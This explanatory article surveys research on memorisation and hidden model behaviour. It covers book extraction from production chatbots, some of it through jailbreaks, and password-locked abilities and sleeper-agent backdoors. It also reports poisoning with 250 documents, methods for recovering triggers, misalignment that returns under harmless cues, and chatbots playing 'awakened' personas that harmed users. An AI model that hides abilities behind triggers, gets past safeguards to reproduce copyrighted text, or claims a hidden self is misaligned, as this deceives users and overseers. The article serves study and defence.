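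Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Yet about 96% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* fell within passages that the model could produce with a probability of at least 0.1% when prompted with the preceding text, and 43% fell within passages it could produce with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the share was below 0.4% in every model. Most of the books resembled *Sandman Slim* more than *Harry Potter*. The heavily memorised books were often popular ones, which are quoted widely online, so the pattern fits the effect of repetition.

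The models also differed in ways that size doesn't explain. At a threshold of 1%, the share of *Harry Potter* was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B but 25% for the older Llama 1 65B, which is nearly as large and was also trained on Books3.

These tests supply a true prefix every time, so they don't show that anyone could get a whole book out of a model. Cooper and colleagues tried to do this with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the first few words of the book and let it continue from its own output, using a search method that looks for the most probable text. They supplied nothing else except the chapter headings. The model produced an almost exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The prompt was so short that practically all of the text must have come from the weights.

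Commercial chatbots are harder to test. They have had post-training, their providers may filter the output, and users can't see the probabilities. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model a short piece from the beginning of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. To exclude coincidences, Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

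| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they don't show which model has memorised most. *Harry Potter* was again unusual. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Ahmed and colleagues could not get any of the four models to start reproducing *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or a novel from July 2025 that they included because none of the models could have trained on it.

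GPT-4.1's low score mostly reflects refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the book when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The second procedure gave the model more of the real text, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the first result clearly underestimated what the model had stored.

When prompted for the text of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote many pages with the right characters and events, but no passage was long and exact enough to count as extracted text. A reader without the book could easily have mistaken the output for the original. The model must have learned something about the novel, but it was composing new sentences. Any fluent answer about a supposedly hidden memory could also be newly composed, and there is often no original to check it against.

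Further training can bring out more memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then prompted them with plot summaries of other books by the same author. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, although this measure was generous because it combined exact passages from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The result suggests that ordinary prompts miss a lot of memorised text. It is not evidence that a better prompt could have extracted that text, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

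### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that models hold but do not state when prompted, which extraction studies miss. They asked three open models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which record label an artist belonged to, and which company made a product. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess, so a correct answer is less likely to be an inference.

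For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The score can be based on the model's output, for example the probability that it generates the answer, or on its internal activations. For the internal score, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. The training questions were separate from the test questions.

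One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Two answers were acceptable ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Its probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in three of the eight pairs. When Gekhman and colleagues showed the model each answer and asked whether it was true, it ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, but a random ordering would do this one time in fifteen, so the example only illustrates the method.

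Across all the questions, however, the probe beat the best outside score for every model and every subject, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, or 7.2% under stricter conditions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

These models therefore probably hold some facts that they hardly ever output. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and the probe could only recognise answers that somebody had supplied. The correct answer can also rank first among the candidates even if the model holds no other information about the subject. The study covered small models and used only one wording of each question, so another wording might have produced some of the missing answers. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts may still have a probability of up to about 0.3%.

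Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy is lost this way. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the samples, using the probe would have raised accuracy to 32.0%. A chat user cannot run such a probe, because it needs the model's activations.

### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

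Whether a model produces a fact can also depend on which part of the fact the prompt gives. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the study used invented celebrities so that the facts could not appear anywhere else in the models' training data. Some sentences always put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that has learned this sentence may complete it when given the name, but fail to give the name when asked who directed the film.

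*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the effect partly to the way models are trained. When a sentence gives a name before a film, next-token prediction rewards the model for producing the film after the name, but that sentence never requires it to produce the name after the film. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that larger datasets don't remove the problem. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few things come up constantly and most come up very rarely, and even trillions of tokens will contain many facts in only one order. Their remedy is to train on every text a second time with the words reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

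Researchers were still studying the reversal curse in April 2026, when *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, a paper on the curse and bidirectionality, appeared. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 can't show how badly the curse affects the largest current models, which may have seen most well-known facts in both orders. For obscure facts, it remains a good reason to ask about the fact in the reverse direction before concluding that a model never learned it.

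## Experiments with secret inputs planted during training

When a model fails to produce a fact, researchers often can't tell whether the weights lack the fact or the prompt was wrong. They can avoid this problem by training a model to produce a chosen behaviour in response to a secret input, called the trigger. They then know what the weights hold and which input brings it out. Security researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call it poisoning when an attacker plants one by secretly adding examples to the training data.

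### Two behaviours in one set of weights

The training data for a trigger contain two kinds of example. Some pair an ordinary prompt with one kind of response, and others pair a prompt that includes the trigger with another kind. The prompts are otherwise alike, so only the trigger predicts which response comes next, and training adjusts the weights until the network makes use of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used this method to hide an ability behind a password. The finished model approximates

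$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the password} \\ p_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $p_{\text{strong}}$ is the behaviour of a capable model and $p_{\text{weak}}$ that of a much poorer one. The same weights produce both behaviours.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a password-locked model has the strong ability, though nobody without the password would notice it.

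They then tried to recover the ability without the password by training the locked model further on correct answers. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single worked example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. One short program cannot teach a model to program, so the extra training must have activated an ability that was already in the weights. In models locked on several subjects, training on examples from one subject usually restored the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

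Rewarding correct answers, without showing any, was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked badly for mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce.

The researchers had added these locks to finished models, which might explain why they opened easily. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

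All of these unlocking methods changed the weights, so their success doesn't show that a user could find another prompt that works. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden by ordinary training may depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present, and may be less prominent in the model than recently trained ones.

### Whether later training removes a trigger

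The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave well unless a trigger appeared, and then to repeat a hostile sentence or write code with security holes. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, the triggered behaviour survived three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

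This result is compatible with the ease of unlocking a password-locked model, because the training had a different goal in each experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted the hidden behaviour to appear without its trigger. The safety training was meant to stop it from appearing with the trigger, and training with few or no triggered prompts plausibly does little to change that behaviour.

Later work suggests that triggers often survive further training, but not always. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that triggers planted in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, survived fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracked a wide range of planted agent behaviours through later fine-tuning and found that some disappeared, some partly survived and others persisted.

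There is less evidence on triggers planted during pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a planted trigger. They did not test realistic post-training, and they described earlier findings on it as inconclusive. One study they cite found that such triggers survived post-training, but its models had at most seven billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that triggers persisted more in larger models, but they planted those triggers after pretraining.

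### How little training data a trigger needs

Souly and colleagues mainly tested whether larger training sets dilute a trigger. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. In each training set, a fixed number of documents paired a trigger with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100.

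The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A tiny share of the training data can therefore create a switch, so even rare text might create one by accident. However, producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

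### What a trigger activates

Unlike a password, a trigger often works even if it is not exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger on models they had trained. In a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, even one token set off the behaviour about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also set off planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues, however, found that similar-looking phrases rarely had any effect on their models. How exact a trigger must be seems to depend on the model and its training.

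A trigger can also activate an ability that the model already uses, through some of the same parts of the network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which triggers planted during pretraining switch the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. About three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model.

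*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language switches and found that the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Some other features could make a model continue in French or German with no trigger in the prompt, but this required intervening on the activations.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

There are far too many possible phrases to find a trigger by trying them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrowed the search by drawing on the examples used to plant the trigger, which they found models often memorise especially well. Given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, many models with triggers wrote out such examples, including the trigger.

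Their scanner collects 510 outputs from the suspect model and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then scores each string on three signs of a trigger: the string receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, the model's next-token predictions become unusually certain, and the output differs greatly from what the model would otherwise write. The scanner then tests the ten highest-scoring strings.

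The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of these, the phrase it recovered did not resemble the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a commercial model through a chat window.

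The scanner may also miss triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was a topic combined with a certain tone. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the planted behaviour, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it was less thorough than the original procedure.

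Another method looks for the trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When an attacker knew about the method and tried to defeat it, the method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and the triggers worked as well as before. So far, researchers can recover many unknown triggers, but mostly in small models and when nobody has tried to prevent it.

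### Triggers that search cannot find

Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists can be hard in the worst case, and someone can also deliberately build a model that is hard to search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) does this with digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key would take too long to be practical. A backdoored model can check each input for a valid signature and misbehave only when it finds one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that someone who can only send inputs to such a model cannot feasibly find even one that makes it behave differently from the original model.

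In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights to make a backdoor that resists even someone who can read those weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists this among the constructions claimed to have that property. These guarantees depend on the usual assumption in cryptography that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Nobody has proved this assumption, but internet security also depends on it.

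Kaneko's own result is that training on labelled examples alone cannot give this protection. If an attacker trains a model on a sample of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, and the model then responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule that defines a trigger. A defender with a labelled sample of the same size can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

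Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new sequences correctly and the defender's 85–93%. In the other version, the rule multiplied the 16 numbers by secret factors, added the results, and used the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Both sides then scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

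The theorem assumes that the defender already has a good sample of triggers, which limits how much it helps in practice. Kaneko argues that finding the triggers is the only obstacle, but it is a large one for a chat user with no examples and no access to the weights.

### Switches that nobody planted

Cryptography makes it possible for a model to contain a state that one secret input activates and no search will find. Testing cannot rule this out for a given model, but that is no reason to believe that any particular secret phrase works. In every experiment so far, somebody had prepared the weights to respond to the trigger. A password trained into one model has no special effect on another, and none of these triggers gave general access to what a model had learned.

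A better argument for the popular claim is that ordinary post-training might create similar switches by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Mixing harmless data into the training seems to prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on such mixtures, asked them general questions, and then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as code.

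| Model | Bad answers without the cue, for mixtures with up to 90% insecure code | With the cue, 20% insecure code | With the cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The models looked safe on the standard questions, but a harmless formatting instruction that resembled the training data brought the bad behaviour back. Cues related to code still triggered it after further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation.

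Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. Here too, Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions of a similar form and instructions with the opposite meaning could bring the behaviour back. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a new token was meant to be the only trigger for the bad behaviour, but other cues raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the training context.

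This is good evidence that post-training can leave unintended switches, and that behaviour which seems to have gone may return in the right context. It doesn't show how common such switches are in commercial assistants. Dubiński and colleagues put the bad data in on purpose and describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. The accidental cues were also much less reliable than planted triggers, and worked because they resembled something in that model's training. A phrase that worked on every chatbot would need to resemble something in the training of each one. Nasr and colleagues' repetitive prompt, which worked on ChatGPT but not on the other commercial models they tried, may have exploited such an accidental switch.

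## Measurements of how context changes internal representations

A prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights. Anyone with an open model's files can record these activations and compare them between contexts. Such recordings show how much a prompt alone can change the model's internal state, and help explain why some users believe they have awakened a chatbot.

### How researchers read an activation

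Researchers look for directions in activation vectors. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates that varies with something recognisable, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers use combinations because a single coordinate rarely means much by itself.

One tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, the kind of classifier that Gekhman and colleagues used to pick out correct answers. The researcher collects activations $h$ for examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

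$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The probe then has to work on fresh examples, because with thousands of coordinates some combination will separate almost any small set of labels. If it does, the activations contain the information. The model may still make no use of it.

A simpler tool is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations over replies that show some trait, averages them again over replies that don't, and subtracts:

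$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far new activations extend along the vector $v$. They can also steer it by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the trait gets stronger. Steering is the better test of whether the direction affects behaviour, because monitoring shows only a correlation. But Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering.

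### Familiar words in an invented arrangement

After pretraining, a language model has a fairly stable representation of the word "apple", close to those of other fruits. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt could override this. They placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a list of words by a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. The model never saw the grid, so to predict the next word well, it had to infer from the list which words were neighbours.

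Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent part of the list, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the first two directions, the words were arranged roughly as they were on the grid after a long list, but not after a short one. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

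To avoid relying on pictures, Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose the invented order is apple–car–bird, and each representation is a single number. If apple is at 0, car at 5 and bird at 1, the energy is $25 + 16 = 41$. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to $1 + 1 = 2$. (It would also fall to zero if all the words had the same representation, but the plots and the model's good predictions ruled that out.)

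The energy in Llama fell as the list got longer. The model's predictions improved slowly up to a certain length and much faster after that. The energy reached its minimum shortly before this fast phase, and larger grids needed longer lists to reach it. Park and colleagues compared the accuracy curve with the one a model would produce by copying neighbours it had already seen in the list, and the two didn't match.

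But copying probably plays some part. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found that the activations represented both graphs at once, in separate sets of directions. Moving late-layer activations from one run into another carried over almost all of the preference for one graph. They conclude that the model works out the structure and copies recent transitions in parallel.

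The results were different for words that the model already strongly associated with one another. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in the usual order. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and gave the model sequences of days generated by walks on that ring. The usual circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day according to the scrambled ring. So a prompt can make a model act on a new structure without erasing the old one, which remains the larger part of its internal state.

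The way context reorganises representations can depend on the form of the prompt. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations for successive tokens as points on a path and measures how sharply the path bends. In Gemma 2 27B, the path got straighter with more context, both for ordinary prose and for walks on a grid, and on the grid straighter paths were associated with better predictions. When the prompt gave worked examples as questions and answers, straightening was inconsistent and had little to do with whether the model solved the task. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a model has several ways of using context and that the form of the prompt determines which one it uses.

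### Conversations that reverse "factual" and "non-factual"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that resemble ordinary chat use more closely than lists of random words do. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model's identity, with yes and no correct equally often. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", recorded the activations at the answer word, and fitted a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers.

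Their margin score summarises how well the probe separates the two answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-) \right]$$

If a question's factual answer scores 2 and its non-factual answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the probe scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones overall.

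Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two sample questions with wrong answers. The probe's margin for other science questions went from clearly positive to negative. One objection is that the probe had never measured factuality, only something like "the answer I am supposed to give", which normally coincides with the truth. To address this, they refitted the probe on questions from both normal and opposite-day prompts, which forced it to find a direction that separates fact from falsehood under either rule. They used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

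These experiments replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, which had already appeared in a research paper, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for generic science questions stayed positive throughout. For questions on the topic under discussion, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective sensations), it turned negative. The model's answers changed in much the same pattern:

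| Correct answers by Gemma 3 27B | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In the consciousness row, "correct" means what the researchers counted as correct, because people disagree about whether language models have experiences. The chakras row is less open to dispute.

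Gemma had not written either conversation, but the results were similar when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. Text presented to the model as its own earlier replies can therefore have a similar effect to text it produced, which makes it hard to attribute the change to the model thinking about itself. In a scripted argument between two chatbots over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the chatbot criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative.

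Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious. The effect seems to depend on whether the text puts the model into a role. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret their results this way, and prefer to say that the representations fit the character the model is playing rather than that its beliefs have changed.

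The conversation may instead change what the probe measures. The direction might track factuality in short prompts and something else in long ones, in which case it would be too strong to say that the model now represents a falsehood as fact. The refitted probe handles opposite day but may not handle every other context. Lampinen and colleagues also warn against assuming that a direction has a fixed meaning, and say they have not found the mechanism behind the changes. They tested few conversations. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. A Qwen model reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation, so they couldn't use it for the rest.

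A steering experiment gives further reason to doubt that directions in a model's activations have fixed meanings. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer. With no prior conversation, shifting the activations along it made the model more likely to answer yes to both sets of topic questions. After the chakras conversation, the same shift made the model more likely to answer no, while after the consciousness conversation it again made yes more likely. An interpretation of a model's internal states based on one context can therefore be wrong in another, and there is no general way yet to tell when.

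### Steering an assistant's character

Persona vectors, the directions for character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are also differences of means. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, extracting them takes only a plain description of the trait, and developers can use the vectors to watch for unwanted traits and weaken them without retraining.

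Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction in activation space that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and averaged the activations for each character. In all three models, the characters differed most along nearly the same line, with bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' normal assistant replies lay near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation for those normal replies minus the average for all the characters.

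Researchers steered the models away from the assistant's end while asking questions such as "Who are you?". Under moderate steering, the models more often took on a character fully. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant's end made harmful answers much less common when prompts asked the models to play characters likely to give such answers.

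These models were not trained to be mystics, and the base versions of Gemma and a related Llama model suggest that the mystical material came from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered the base models towards the assistant's end of the axis, the text they wrote about themselves mentioned supportive jobs such as therapist and consultant more often, and spiritual or religious purposes less often. The axis seems to exist before post-training, which then places the assistant at one end of it.

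Ordinary conversation moves models along the axis too. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included demands that the model stop hedging and reflect on its own nature, and requests to describe what its existence feels like, which are the kinds of messages people write when they are trying to awaken a chatbot.

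A model's position in a given reply depended mostly on the user's latest message. A statistical model given only that message explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The model doesn't seem to move gradually into a new state that then persists on its own. The history of a conversation still matters indirectly, because it influences the user's latest message.

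If position along the axis causes the odd behaviour, then holding the position steady should prevent it. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which changes an activation $h$ only when it falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $v$ has length one and the threshold is 5, an activation that measures 2 along $v$ gives a minimum of −3. The formula therefore adds $3v$, which raises the measurement to 5. An activation that measures 6 is unchanged. Lu and colleagues report that capping activations in several layers at once reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

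The axis captures only part of a model's internal activity. Together, all the directions that distinguish the characters account for 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary assistant replies. Much of the rest presumably reflects the content and grammar of the reply, so a model that has taken on the character of a mystic is still doing much of the same processing.

### What a model can put into words

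Many awakening prompts ask the model to describe what is hidden inside it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how much a model could describe, even in principle. The paper introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.) The lens measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

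The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture as an example of automatic activity. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the language model's J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the research with Lindsey several times while it was under way, so their commentary was not a fully independent check. *J-Space*, an explanatory article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

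If Gurnee and colleagues are right, much of a model's processing is not available for it to report. A model asked to speak from its deepest layers will still answer, because it can always produce more text, but its answer cannot be a full readout of those layers. A model may also be ready to mention a concept and still describe itself inaccurately.

### Reports of awakened models

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found that from early April 2025, many users of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, reported that their chatbot had "awakened" or that some entity had emerged in it. These personas often claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and a flame. Users shared "seed" prompts for bringing them out, and longer texts for moving a particular persona to another chat or another company's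 model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, another 2025 forum essay, collects similar experiences. Chatbots named themselves, often "Nova", and told users that their conversations had changed something. Some users came to serious harm. One, with no history of mental illness, had a psychotic episode after about a week of talking to a chatbot.

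In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez says she had recorded 115 cases and guesses that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. One commenter used the same short text to bring up the same persona on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before they answer tended to drop the persona and return to their usual manner.

The core of these accounts is credible because different people independently saw chatbots change character, often in similar ways, and Lopez could reproduce the change. They are weaker evidence about what caused it, because they come from people who chose to post online, full transcripts are rare, and the chatbots wrote most of the text in many of the posts.

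The usual explanation is role-playing. According to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, pretraining makes a model very good at inferring from small clues what kind of text it is continuing, and post-training rewards it for replies that people like. A user who hints that the model has a hidden self is therefore likely to see it play that role. The person who had the psychotic episode later recognised this: "I was asking leading questions, and it kept giving back leading responses."

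The measurements fit this explanation well. Lu and colleagues found a mystical register at the far end of the Assistant Axis, and talk about a model's own nature moves the model in that direction. Lampinen and colleagues got the same internal reversal from a script written by somebody else, and saw it switch back when the speaker changed. A persona that a paragraph of text can bring up on five companies' models is most likely one that all five can play as a role, since it would be odd for a unique hidden self to have exactly the same personality in each.

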